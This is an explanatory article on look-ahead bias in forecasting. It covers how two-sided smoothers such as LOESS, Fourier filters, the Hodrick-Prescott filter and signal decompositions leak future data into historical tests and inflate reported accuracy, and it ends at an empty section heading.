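# Look-ahead bias in real-time smoothing: why two-sided filters such as LOESS and Fourier methods cannot be used for live forecasting

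## What does smoothing do, and what separates a one-sided from a two-sided filter?

Smoothing reduces the irregular variation in a series of observations so that its slower movement is easier to see. Economists smooth output figures to find the trend in an economy, and retailers smooth sales to judge whether underlying demand is rising. Many popular methods compute the smoothed value for a date partly from observations made after that date. This is harmless, and often desirable, in a chart of the past. But a forecasting model that takes the smoothed values as inputs in a historical test uses information that it will not have in live use. Forecasters call the resulting error in its measured accuracy look-ahead bias.

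The usual warning that methods such as LOESS and Fourier smoothing cannot be used for live forecasting therefore applies to the smoothed history. A forecaster can legitimately rerun LOESS each month on the data so far, but the resulting values differ from the ones in the chart and behave worse.

### Signal, noise and weights

The standard model splits each observation into two parts. Proietti and Luati (2008), in *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis*, write it as

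$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the observation at date $t$, $\mu_t$ is the signal (the slowly changing component one wants to know) and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise (the irregular variation around it). In their version the noise at one date is independent of the noise at any other. Nobody observes $\mu_t$ directly, and the split depends partly on the purpose. The summer peak in ice-cream sales is a nuisance to someone studying ten years of growth and the whole point to someone ordering stock for July.

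Zhu's *Smoothing Signals for Decision Sensemaking*, a textbook chapter on forecasting for managers, describes how daily COVID-19 counts fluctuated in 2020 because of weekends, testing delays and reporting backlogs. Analysts began plotting seven-day averages instead. In Zhu's running business example, a retailer sells 1,020, 1,090, 1,015, 1,120 and 1,030 units in successive weeks. Weekly sales change by as much as 105 units from one week to the next, while the three-week averages, about 1,042, 1,075 and 1,055, change by at most about 33. Five weeks are too few to show whether demand is growing, but a manager who watches the averages is less likely to reorder because of one good week.

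Averaging is the simplest way to smooth, as NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?* puts it in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, and most of the fancier methods are averages too, with unequal weights. A linear filter estimates the signal at date $t$ by

$$\hat\mu_t = \sum_{j=-p}^{q} w_j \, y_{t+j}.$$

The weights $w_j$ apply to past observations when $j$ is negative, to the present one when $j = 0$, and to future ones when $j$ is positive. They normally add up to one, so a constant series passes through unchanged. If $q = 0$, the sum stops at the present and the filter is one-sided, which engineers call causal. If $q > 0$ and at least one future weight is nonzero, the filter is two-sided.

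The weights can differ from date to date, and near the ends of a series they must. In the lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance*, Vansteenberghe (2026) collects all the weights in a square matrix $S$, so that the smoothed series is $Sy$. Row $t$ lists the weights that produce the smoothed value for date $t$. A smoother is one-sided when every entry to the right of the diagonal is zero. Checking these entries is useful for an unfamiliar method, since its name or algorithm may not show whether it is one-sided.

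### A step in the data

An example series with no noise is 10 for four periods and then 16 for four more. A centred three-term average uses the current observation and one on each side, while a trailing one uses the current observation and the two before it.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Centred average | – | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | – |
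| Trailing average | – | – | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

In period 4 the series has not yet risen, but the centred average is already 12 because a third of its weight is on the period 5 value of 16. The trailing average first reaches 12 in period 5 and reaches 16 in period 7, one period after the centred average.

Both rules take the mean of three successive observations, and they differ only in the date they assign to the result. The centred rule assigns the mean of periods 3, 4 and 5 to period 4, although nobody could calculate it until period 5 was over. A model that predicts period 5 from the smoothed value for period 4 would therefore be using information about period 5 that the raw data through period 4 do not contain.

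The centred date is better for describing the past. The centred average starts to move one period early and finishes one period late, so it correctly places the change between periods 4 and 5. The trailing average shows the same change one period late, and longer windows increase the delay. *Moving averages*, an entry in the statistics reference StatsRef, recommends centred averages for analysing an existing series and explains that they are rare elsewhere because they need data on future events. Vansteenberghe makes the same distinction for regressions over a moving window, where a centred window is preferable for historical description but infeasible in real time.

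Some software applies a two-sided filter by default. The `ma` function described in R Documentation's *Moving-average smoothing*, from a widely used forecasting package for the statistical language R, averages from $k$ periods before the date to $k$ periods after it. CRAN's *Moving Averages for Trend Analysis*, the tutorial for another R package, applies that package's default alignment to monthly vehicle production in Brazil. The three-month average for February 2018 is 220,643, the mean of January, February and March. The six-month average for March works out as the mean of two windows, January to June and February to July, so it includes production from four months later. Setting the alignment option to "right" gives a trailing average, which is one-sided.

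### LOESS, Fourier filters and smoothing splines

It is easy to see which observations a three-term average uses, but harder with the methods people choose when they want an attractive curve.

LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing) fits a separate line or parabola around each date by weighted least squares, giving the nearest observations the most weight. The smoothed value is the value of the fitted curve at that date. In the middle of a series, the nearby observations used in the fit come from both before and after the date.

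Fourier low-pass filtering expresses the whole series as a sum of sine and cosine waves, discards the waves that oscillate faster than a chosen cutoff, and adds up the rest. Each wave runs the full length of the sample, so changing the last observation generally changes every smoothed value, including the first.

A smoothing spline fits a single curve to the entire series, keeping both the squared distances from the observations and the curve's bending small. A tuning parameter sets the trade-off between the two. The Hodrick-Prescott filter, which macroeconomists use to separate trend from business cycle, uses the same principle.

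All of these methods are two-sided when applied to a complete series in the ordinary way. Zhu keeps LOESS as a visual benchmark but advises against using it as an operational signal because it is harder to explain and maintain. Those are fair reasons, but its use of later data is a stronger one. The chapter's sample code fits LOESS to every week of sales and plots the curve in the same chart as a trailing average and an exponential smoother (an average that gives older data less weight). The LOESS curve uses later sales at every date except the last, while the other two use none, so a reader who compares them by eye is comparing methods with different data.

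### Real-time and final estimates

Comparing like with like requires keeping track of two dates: the date the estimate is about, and the date of the last observation that went into it. Write $\hat\mu_{t|s}$ for the estimate of the signal at date $t$ from observations up to date $s$. The real-time estimate is $\hat\mu_{t|t}$, and Proietti and Luati use the same name for it. If $T$ is the last date in the full sample, the final estimate is $\hat\mu_{t|T}$. The revision is the difference between them,

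$$\hat\mu_{t|T} - \hat\mu_{t|t}.$$

(Statistical agencies also revise the observations themselves. That is a separate matter, and the notation here treats the observations as fixed.)

Suppose we smooth the step series with a centred average that, when one neighbour is missing, averages the two remaining observations. At the end of period 4, the estimate for period 4 is the mean of 10 and 10, so $\hat\mu_{4|4} = 10$. With the full sample it is $\hat\mu_{4|8} = 12$, a revision of 2. For period 5, the real-time estimate is 13 and the final one is 14. For period 8, both are 16 because the sample has no period 9.

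This last equality holds for every smoother, because setting $t = T$ in the definitions makes the real-time and final estimates both equal to $\hat\mu_{T|T}$. The last row of the matrix $S$ has no entries to the right of the diagonal, so the last value of any smoothed series is the output of a one-sided filter, even if earlier values are two-sided. A live forecast starts from that last value, so the second side of a two-sided smoother, which makes the historical curve look so good, contributes nothing when the forecast is made.

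Proietti and Luati's opening example smooths monthly US housing starts from January 1959 to October 2007 with a 21-month window, which covers ten months on either side of each date. Housing starts peaked at the end of 2005 and then fell steeply. The two-sided trend stops in December 2006, the last month with ten later observations, so it omits the ten months an analyst in October 2007 would most have wanted. The analyst could estimate those months by fitting the curve to the available data, but the estimate for January 2007 would then rest on 20 observations and the one for October on only 11. The analyst could also extend the series with forecasts and apply the full window, but the forecasts have to come from the same data, so they can't replace the missing later observations.

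Why later data help so much is easiest to see in a method that keeps the two kinds of estimate apart. The Kalman filter updates an estimate of a hidden quantity each time an observation arrives. Toledo (2022), in *UltimateKalman*, a paper on software for the purpose, notes that one can hope to compute its estimates almost in real time, whereas the smoothed estimates come only after a time lag. *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data* (2026), an economics paper that recovers shocks to household income, gives the standard formula that leads from one to the other. For a single signal it reads

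$$\hat\mu_{t|T} = \hat\mu_{t|t} + J_t\left(\hat\mu_{t+1|T} - \hat\mu_{t+1|t}\right).$$

The final estimate is the real-time estimate plus a correction. The bracket measures how far later data have moved the estimate for date $t+1$ from the forecast made at date $t$, and the factor $J_t$, which follows from the model, determines how much of that difference to carry back. The calculation starts at $T$, where there is nothing to correct, and works backwards. In the income example, one cannot tell at once whether a jump in a household's income is permanent or temporary, so the correction uses income in the following years to help tell them apart.

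How much later data improves an estimate depends on the signal. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (2015), a tutorial paper from physics, simulates a system that switches between two states and is measured by an unreliable instrument. The smoothed estimates show no delay, since they use past and future readings equally, and they are less uncertain than the one-sided estimates. Their advantage grows when the system stays in each state for a long time, because averaging over many readings then helps more. It disappears when the instrument is no better than chance. Forecasters usually track trends that move slowly compared with the noise, so much of the smoothed history's accuracy comes from data that a live forecast lacks.

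### Describing the past, estimating the present, forecasting the future

The university lecture slides *State-Space Models II* classify tasks by comparing the two dates in $\hat\mu_{t|s}$. The task is smoothing if the data run past the date of interest ($s > t$), filtering if they end on it ($s = t$), and forecasting if they end before it ($s < t$). The term "filtering" can be confusing because people who work with these models reserve it for the one-sided case, while in general usage a filter is any weighted average of the kind defined above, including a two-sided one.

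In *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier*, Wildi (2026) argues that estimating the present and forecasting the future share the same foundations. He illustrates this with an artificial series in which each shock fades by a tenth per period and disappears after nine. The five-period-ahead forecast with the smallest mean squared error has a correlation of about 0.51, by his formula, with the value it is meant to predict, but 0.86 with the current value. Because this forecast mostly tracks the current value, an error in estimating the present passes more or less directly into it.

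A forecast can use a smoothed value only if the last observation in that value, given by the second date in the notation, is no later than the date of the forecast. The shape of the filter does not matter. For example, a forecast of housing starts made in December 2006, with data through that month, can use the real-time estimate for December. It can also use the two-sided estimate for February 2006, because the ten later months in that estimate had all been observed by December. It cannot use the two-sided estimate for December 2006, which includes housing starts through October 2007.

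## How does a two-sided smooth put future data into a forecasting model?

Future data usually leaks into a forecasting model when an analyst smooths the whole series before splitting it. For example, an analyst might smooth twenty years of monthly sales to remove the noise, then fit a model on the earlier months and test it on the later ones. Each month's smoothed value includes sales from the months after it, so the model's inputs contain part of the number it has to predict, even though every test month comes after every fitting month. *Agentic Trading* (2026), which covers trading systems built on language models, names centred moving averages as one way for future prices to get into a test on past data.

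The size of the leak depends on how much weight the smoother puts on later dates, and also on the model's other inputs.

### Where each method puts its future weights

Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, introduced the method now known as LOESS. To smooth at a given date, the user chooses how many of the nearest observations to include. If $h$ is the distance to the farthest of them, an observation at distance $d$ gets the "tricube" weight

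$$W = \left(1-\left(\frac{d}{h}\right)^3\right)^3 \quad \text{for } d<h,$$

and zero beyond that. (SAS's *The LOESS Procedure* multiplies this by 32/5, which changes nothing because only the relative weights matter.) LOESS then fits its line with these weights.

In the middle of an evenly spaced series, the window is symmetric, so the slope of the line does not affect its height at the centre and the fit reduces to a weighted average. If the window holds the seven nearest observations, counting the one being smoothed, the outermost two lie exactly at distance $h$ and get no weight. The other five get 0.100, 0.256, 0.287, 0.256 and 0.100, so 36% of the weight falls on later dates. Real windows are usually much wider. Cleveland suggests half the observations as a starting point. With 240 months of data, that window reaches almost five years into the future.

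Cleveland requires this symmetry because "there is no reason to treat points to the left" differently from those to the right. He is correct for a scatterplot whose horizontal axis is not time, such as his example plotting the lead in the blood of 158 smelter workers against the result of a simpler blood test. But on a time axis, the points to the right are later observations, which a forecaster does not have yet.

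The robust version of LOESS uses future data in a less obvious way. After the first fit, it gives less weight to observations that are far from the curve relative to the median distance over the entire series, and then fits again. New data can therefore slightly change a smoothed value whose window ended years before the forecast date. The manual that AT&T Bell Laboratories distributed with its LOESS code gives the ordinary version as a weighted sum whose weights do not depend on the observed values. This makes it easy to see which later dates the ordinary version uses, but the robust step makes them harder to identify. Choosing the window width by cross-validation on the full series, as Cleveland does for the lead data, adds another small dependence on later data.

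Fourier filters reach further. For an ideal low-pass filter with cutoff $\omega_c$, CCRMA's *The Ideal Lowpass Filter*, from Stanford's computer music centre, derives the weight on an observation $n$ periods away as

$$w_n = \frac{\sin(\omega_c n)}{\pi n}.$$

A centred three-term average becomes one-sided if the analyst waits one period before reporting it. The ideal low-pass filter's weights shrink slowly and extend indefinitely into both the past and the future, so, as CCRMA notes, no delay is long enough to make it one-sided.

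A finite sample changes the weights. MIT's *Circular Convolution*, a signal-processing handout, shows that filtering by multiplying two transforms amounts to taking a weighted average over a series that repeats forever. The repetition comes from the waves themselves. *Fourier Theorems DFT* explains that each of them completes a whole number of cycles in the sample, so their sum starts again from the first observation as soon as it passes the last one. If the sample has $N$ observations and the filter keeps the mean and the $K$ slowest waves, the weight at distance $d$ is

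$$w_d = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\sin\left(\pi(2K+1)d/N\right)}{\sin\left(\pi d/N\right)},$$

with $(2K+1)/N$ on the date itself.

For ten years of monthly data ($N = 120$), a filter that keeps cycles of two years or longer has $K = 5$. The smoothed value for the first January puts 9.2% of its weight on that January, 9.0% on the following February, and 9.0% on the last December, almost ten years later, which the calculation treats as the month before that January. Wavelet and mode decompositions, which split a series into components in other ways, can also use later data when an analyst computes them on the whole series.

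*FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, shows how large the effect can be. Zeris trained a small language model to predict the next character in 256-character passages of Shakespeare, and put a Fourier filter inside its attention mechanism, which determines how much each position in the text contributes to a prediction. The ordinary model had a test loss of 1.472, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 23% for the correct character. With a broad Fourier filter, the loss was 0.023, equivalent to about 98%. The model could not achieve this when generating text, because the later characters that the filter uses would not exist yet. One-sided filters did slightly worse than the ordinary model, with losses between 1.487 and 1.540.

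Zeris regards the narrower filters, which reached 0.326, as free of look-ahead bias because shuffling the test text made their loss much worse. I think that inference is weak.

A narrow Fourier filter also uses every later position. Shuffling would hurt both a model that exploits future text in its proper order and one that uses no future text. Zeris's own summary describes the leakage from these filters as mild, not absent. The one-sided filters covered only half of each passage, so comparing against them does not show how much of the improvement was genuine.

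### The Hodrick-Prescott filter and the Kalman smoother

The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter chooses the trend $g_t$ that minimises

$$\sum_t (y_t-g_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\left[(g_t-g_{t-1})-(g_{t-1}-g_{t-2})\right]^2.$$

The second sum penalizes bending, measured by changes in the trend's slope. When the penalty $\lambda$ is zero, the trend is the series itself, and as $\lambda$ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists almost always set $\lambda$ to 1600 for quarterly data. Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, traces this number to a judgement by Hodrick and Prescott that a large cyclical movement in a quarter is about 5% and a large change in the trend is about one eighth of a percent. The ratio of the two is 40, and $\lambda$ is the square of that ratio, 1600.

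Later data enter through the second sum. The trend value $g_t$ appears in the change of slope at $t$, but also in those at $t+1$ and $t+2$, which tie it to $g_{t+1}$ and $g_{t+2}$. Those values must stay close to their own observations and are tied in turn to later ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives, away from the ends of the sample,

$$g_t+\lambda\left(g_{t+2}-4g_{t+1}+6g_t-4g_{t-1}+g_{t-2}\right)=y_t,$$

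which treats the past and the future identically.

Hamilton solves this for the weights. With a penalty of 1600, the current quarter gets a weight of only 0.056. The rest is split equally between earlier and later quarters, so 47% of the total weight falls on later quarters, including about a fifth on the next four. The half-life of about six quarters that Hamilton gives for the weights describes the factor $0.8941^j$ in his formula, where $j$ is the distance in quarters. His formula multiplies this factor by a wave-shaped term that keeps the first few weights nearly flat, so the weight is still 0.040 at six quarters and falls to half its central value only at nine. After 15 years the weights are negligible.

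Later refinements do not necessarily help. The boosted HP filter reapplies the HP filter to the residual from the first pass, but *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm* (2023) points out that it still uses future data at every point except the last. One-sided versions exist, but they are different filters.

The HP filter is also a special case of the Kalman smoother. Hamilton shows that the two give identical trends if the cycle is white noise (independent from quarter to quarter), the slope of the trend follows a random walk, and the variance of the cycle is 1600 times that of the changes in slope. His estimates of this ratio for 13 US series range from 0.02 for employment to 9.6 for the real interest rate. The usual HP trend therefore uses data from far in the future because the ratio is set to 1600 by convention, a value that has little support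 in the data.

In a simpler model, the signal follows a random walk and is observed with noise. Vansteenberghe's plots of the implied weights for this model show that exponential weighting uses only present and past data, while the Kalman smoother's weights form a hump centred on the date being estimated. If the signal's steps have half the variance of the noise, the Kalman filter's weights settle at 1/2 on the present, 1/4 on the previous date, 1/8 on the one before that, and so on. The Kalman smoother puts 1/3 on the present, 1/6 on each neighbour, 1/12 on each of the next pair, and so on, so a third of the total weight falls on future data. Software often returns both estimates from the same fitted model, labelled "filtered" and "smoothed", and choosing the smoothed one is enough to leak future data into a forecasting model.

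In forward-backward filtering, the analyst runs a one-sided filter from the start of the series to the end, then runs it over the result from the end to the start. The second pass cancels the delay of the first. If the filter is an exponential smoother with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the two passes together give the same weights as the Kalman smoother above, apart from effects at the ends of the series. *Forward-Backward Filtering*, an online signal-processing text, presents this as an offline method for when the entire signal is in storage.

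Two-pass filtering is easy to miss in code because the underlying filter is legitimate. SciPy's *filtfilt* is a standard Python function for it, and a reader who recognises the filter design may not notice which function applies it. MathWorks' *Anti-Causal, Zero-Phase Filter Implementation* describes the equivalent MATLAB function as "looking into the future". In its example, the two-pass output moves in step with a slow wave while the one-pass output trails behind. Engineers call a filter without this delay zero-phase. According to *Zero-Phase Filters*, such a filter must have symmetric weights, so it cannot be one-sided unless it only rescales the data.

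| Smoother | Weight on the date itself | Weight on later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Centred three-term average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| LOESS, seven nearest observations | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Kalman smoother, example above | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| HP filter, penalty 1600, mid-sample | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Fourier filter, month 60 of 120 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Fourier filter, month 1 of 120 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

These weights are not a problem for historical questions. In *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes*, Gospodinov, Lopez Gaffney and Ng (2026) study whether gradual warming goes with slower growth. They fit slow cosine waves to US temperatures from 1895 to 2023, keeping swings longer than about 32 years. Temperatures from 2020 help determine their trend for 1990, which is fine because they are not forecasting from 1990.

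### False skill in series that nobody can predict

The cleanest way to measure the leak is to use data with no predictability at all, where any apparent skill must be false. Let $x_t$ be white noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the model's only input be the centred three-term average

$$m_t=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3}.$$

The average has variance $\sigma^2/3$. Its covariance with the next value, $x_{t+1}$, is also $\sigma^2/3$, because that value makes up a third of the average and is independent of the rest. The correlation is therefore

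$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma\cdot\sigma/\sqrt{3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.58,$$

and its square is 1/3. A regression on the smoothed value explains a third of the variance of a number that is impossible to predict.

It gets worse if the model also has the two latest raw values, as many models do. Rearranging the definition gives

$$x_{t+1}=3m_t-x_t-x_{t-1},$$

with no error. Zhu's retailer, from the first example of smoothing, sold 1,090, 1,015 and 1,120 units in weeks 2 to 4, so the centred average for week 3 is 1,075. Three times 1,075, minus 1,015 and 1,090, is 1,120, the sales of week 4. An ordinary linear regression would find these coefficients without any help.

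Widening the window reduces the first kind of leak but not the second. On its own, a centred average of $n$ terms explains only $1/n$ of the variance of the next value. But the five-term average for the *previous* period includes $x_{t+1}$, so multiplying it by five and subtracting the four known values again gives the next value exactly. Lagging the smoothed input by one period, a common precaution, is therefore enough only for the three-term average. The five-term average needs a lag of two periods, and the HP filter would need a lag of many years to make the leak negligible.

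White noise is a poor description of prices, so the random walk is a more realistic test. Let $y_t=y_{t-1}+e_t$, where the changes $e_t$ are independent with mean zero. Traders often compare a price with its average, and here the difference is

$$\frac{y_{t-1}+y_t+y_{t+1}}{3}-y_t=\frac{e_{t+1}-e_t}{3}.$$

The difference directly includes the next change, $e_{t+1}$. Their covariance is $\sigma^2/3$ and the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/3$, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

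The sign of the difference matches the sign of the next change 75% of the time. If $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ have opposite signs, which happens half the time, then $e_{t+1}-e_t$ has the sign of $e_{t+1}$. If they have the same sign, it does so only when $e_{t+1}$ is larger in magnitude, which happens in half of those cases and adds another 25%. The result holds for any continuous distribution of changes that is symmetric around zero, including the normal. A rule that buys whenever the smoothed price is above the current one would perform very well in a historical test but have no skill in live use. With a trailing average, the difference contains only $e_t$ and $e_{t-1}$ and is uncorrelated with the next change.

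Longer windows move the false skill to longer horizons. With $k$ observations on each side, the correlation with the next change is $\sqrt{3k/((k+1)(2k+1))}$. For a 21-month window ($k=10$), that is 0.36, and the predicted direction is right 62% of the time if changes are normally distributed. The correlation with the total change over the next $k$ periods is $\sqrt{3(k+1)/(4(2k+1))}$. This is 0.63 for the same window and stays above 0.61 however wide the window gets.

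Hamilton's weights allow the same calculation for the HP filter. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, but in the middle of a long one, the HP trend minus the current value has a correlation of about 0.37 with the next quarter's change and about 0.65 with the change over the next two years.

### When the target is smooth

False skill can also arise with clean inputs if the analyst smooths the forecast target. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) works through a case with independent returns and a trailing mean of the last $W$ returns. Means $h$ periods apart share $W-h$ returns, so their correlation is $(W-h)/W$. Successive values of a 36-month mean have a correlation of 35/36, or 0.972, although the next return is unpredictable.

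A forecast of next month's 36-month mean has no look-ahead bias in the strict sense, because 35 of the 36 returns in the target are already known at the time of the forecast. Its high accuracy is real, but it doesn't show skill at predicting the next return. Scoring the forecast on the next raw return tests that skill.

A centred target can combine both problems. The next period's centred three-term average is the mean of $x_t$, $x_{t+1}$ and $x_{t+2}$. If the series is white noise, a forecaster with data only up to period $t$ knows $x_t$ and can explain a third of the target's variance. If the inputs include this period's centred average and the two latest raw values, the model can also calculate $x_{t+1}$, and the share rises to two thirds. Past data alone explain none of the variance in the next raw value.

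Smoothed targets also limit the data available for fitting the model. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) points out that if a target depends on data up to $H$ periods after its date, a model fitted at date $t$ can use only examples dated $t-H$ or earlier. Even walk-forward evaluation, in which the forecast date moves through history and the model uses only earlier data, therefore needs a gap of $H$ periods between the last training example and the forecast date. In the housing example, a model fitted in December 2006 to the 21-month centred trend can use trend values only up to February 2006. For a target from a full-sample Fourier filter, no gap is long enough, because every past value depends on the last observation in the sample.

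### Stock prices and consumption

Hamilton demonstrates the combined effect on US data. He takes the logarithms of the S&P 500 and real consumer spending, quarterly from 1950 to early 2016, and removes the trend in two ways. When he uses the change from one quarter to the next, past values of either series do little to predict these changes. Stock prices may help slightly to predict consumption, but consumption does not help predict stock prices. When he instead subtracts the HP trend, both series become highly predictable from their own and each other's past values.

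He attributes these patterns to the filter, and the random walk case is evidence for this. With his weights, the HP cycle of a pure random walk has a correlation of about 0.72 with its own value a quarter earlier. A researcher who found the same correlation in the HP cycle of real stock prices would therefore learn nothing from it about the stock market.

Not all of this predictability comes from future data. The HP cycle is also smooth, and neighbouring values share most of their observations. Hamilton notes that a one-sided HP filter would end the artificial ability to predict the future, but that changes in its trend and cycle would still be easy to forecast from their own past. His demonstration is strong evidence against treating the predictability of HP-filtered series as a fact about the economy, but it does not isolate the effect of look-ahead bias.

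The effect of future data is easier to see in his plot of the stock market trend. The ordinary HP trend is nearly flat through the 2000s, so the 2008 crash looks like a temporary departure from it. The filter placed the trend there using the later recovery in prices, which an investor in early 2009 could not have seen. Without those later prices, the one-sided filter attributes much of the fall to the trend itself.

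## How much has this leak inflated published results?

Hamilton's plot shows the leak in a single trend. Researchers measure its effect on forecasts by running the same model twice, once with inputs smoothed over the whole series and once with inputs computed from past data only. In the most complete comparison of this kind, the leak cut the mean squared error of wind-speed forecasts by 79% to 99.7%, depending on the smoothing method. Without the leak, forecasts were worse with smoothed inputs than with unsmoothed ones.

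Most of the evidence comes from applied machine learning, and much of it from hydrology, where researchers usually decompose a series instead of smoothing it once. They split it into several components, from slow to fast, that add up to the original or nearly so, and then feed the components to a neural network or another learning method. This is sensible because each component has a simpler pattern than the raw series.

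The leak occurs when a study processes the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works that decompose all the available data and then split the components. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists this as a common mistake in testing forecasts, along with smoothing or rescaling the whole series before the split.

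### How four decompositions use later values

The discrete wavelet transform splits a series into local averages and local differences over windows that double in length at each level. In the simplest version, the first average covers months 1 and 2, so the slow component for month 1 includes data from month 2. A newer variant, the empirical wavelet transform, has frequency bands that are set from the data. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that its components are weighted averages with the same weights on later dates as on earlier ones.

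Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) slides a window of $L$ dates along the series and looks for patterns that recur across the windows. It then rebuilds one component from each pattern. Every date away from the ends falls in $L$ different windows, and all but one of these extend past it. If the pattern is $u_1,\dots,u_L$, scaled so that its squares add up to one, averaging over the windows puts this weight on an observation $d$ periods away:

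$$w_d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L-|d|}u_l\,u_{l+|d|}.$$

With a window of $L$ dates, the component uses values up to $L-1$ periods in the future. If the window is two dates and neighbouring values tend to move together, the slow component is roughly a quarter of yesterday's value, half of today's and a quarter of tomorrow's.

Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of a series and another through the troughs, then subtracts their average from the series. Repeating this isolates the fastest component, and the procedure then starts again on what remains of the series. Nobody can tell that a value is a peak until the next value arrives, and the curve between two peaks depends on the later peak.

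Variational mode decomposition (VMD) looks for a chosen number of components, each concentrated around its own frequency, and solves for all of them together. Its algorithm works on the Fourier transform of the whole series. To extract the component centred on frequency $\omega_k$, it subtracts the current estimates of the others and multiplies the rest by

$$\frac{1}{1+2\alpha(\omega-\omega_k)^2},$$

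where a larger $\alpha$ gives a narrower component. As with other Fourier filters, a new observation can change the values at every date.

Adding new data changes a decomposition most near the end of the series. In *Two-stage Variational Mode Decomposition and Support Vector Regression for Streamflow Forecasting*, Zuo, Luo and colleagues decomposed 791 months of runoff from China's Wei River, then did it again with one more month added. Most of the first component barely changed, but its last values, where a live forecast starts, changed completely.

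### Errors with and without the leak

In *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024) forecast six series: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. Each model used the previous 12 observations to predict the next one. They used the first three quarters of each series for training and the rest for testing. The main model was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. Its input was the raw data and, in most runs, the components from one decomposition.

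In the leaked runs, the components came from the complete series. In the clean runs, the researchers recomputed them for each test date from the data up to that point. The mean squared errors for three of the series were:

| Forecast | Wind speed | Humidity | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 1.663 | 8.613 | 1.514 |
| LSTM, raw data only | 1.543 | 8.313 | 1.097 |
| LSTM with EMD, leaked | 0.326 | 0.630 | 0.420 |
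| LSTM with EMD, clean | 1.979 | 8.786 | 1.206 |
| LSTM with wavelets, leaked | 0.131 | 0.079 | 0.103 |
| LSTM with wavelets, clean | 1.800 | 8.731 | 1.300 |
| LSTM with SSA, leaked | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| LSTM with SSA, clean | 1.825 | 9.365 | 1.385 |

In forecasts of the next hour's wind speed, the LSTM's typical (root mean squared) error was 1.24 metres per second on raw data, 0.06 with leaked SSA components and 1.35 with clean ones. A researcher who ran only the leaked version would report an almost perfect forecast, even though clean SSA components made the error slightly larger.

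Changing the network did not help. A simple feed-forward network and a transformer both reached wind-speed errors of about 0.37 with leaked EMD components, against 1.57 on raw data, but their errors were above 2 with clean components. Training a separate model on each component and adding up the forecasts, another popular design, did not help either. On wave height, its leaked error was slightly lower than that of the single LSTM with EMD.

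The clean versions had a mean squared error about 5% to 60% higher than the plain LSTM's, though Jiang and colleagues describe them as slightly worse. On four of the six series, all three clean versions did worse than simply repeating the last value.

Hydrologists had already found the problem. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, used a mathematical argument and two comparative experiments on neural networks and support vector machines. They concluded that the low errors reported in this literature were false, and that the same models could make large errors in practice.

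The distortion in any particular published result is harder to establish. Jiang and colleagues identify suspect papers partly by counting data points. One rainfall study, for example, plots components with 660 monthly values, then trains on 495 of them and tests on 165, so the decomposition must have covered the test months. Jiang and colleagues did not rerun that study. Their experiment shows how large the inflation can get, but it doesn't give a correction factor for other studies.

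### The training inputs matter too

The clean runs may still have leaked future data during training. The paper's equations decompose the whole training period at once and use only past data for the test dates, although a caption elsewhere recommends past data for both. If the experiment followed the equations, the training inputs contained later training values, including the value the model was learning to predict. The model would then have learned to rely on information that was unavailable during testing.

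That would explain why the clean versions forecast worse than even repeating the last value. It doesn't change the main finding, because the leaked test scores are false either way. But it makes the comparison with the plain LSTM unfair to decomposition, which might do better if the training inputs were also computed without future data.

In *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) describe four designs that differ in this respect. They name the second after Karthikeyan and Nagesh Kumar, who proposed it in 2013. In all four, a separate model forecasts each component, so the components supply both the inputs and the targets.

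| Design | Training inputs from | Test inputs from | Targets from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Full series | Full series | Full series |
| KN | Whole training period | Data so far | Full series |
| Stepwise | Data so far | Data so far | Full series |
| Fully stepwise | Data so far | Data so far | Data up to the target date |

Under the KN design, models tend to perform well on the training period and worse afterwards, which is consistent with learning from leaked inputs. Splitting the series first and decomposing each part separately has the same weakness, because early values in the training part still depend on later ones. It also creates a second end-point problem where the parts meet.

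The stepwise design removes the leak from the inputs. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Examining the applicability of different sampling techniques*, after testing forecasts of river flow at four stations in China and Canada. Wavelets and VMD still improved the forecasts when the researchers recomputed the decompositions at each date. EMD did not suit forecasting, because the number of components it produces changes as data arrive, and a model trained on six inputs cannot use a seventh.

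Zhang and colleagues got worse results with the same design. They used records from 2007 to 2016 to forecast daily water levels at three Chinese stations with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They measured accuracy with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average level. Stepwise SSA and stepwise VMD both scored below plain XGBoost at all three stations.

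### Which remedies kept a real gain?

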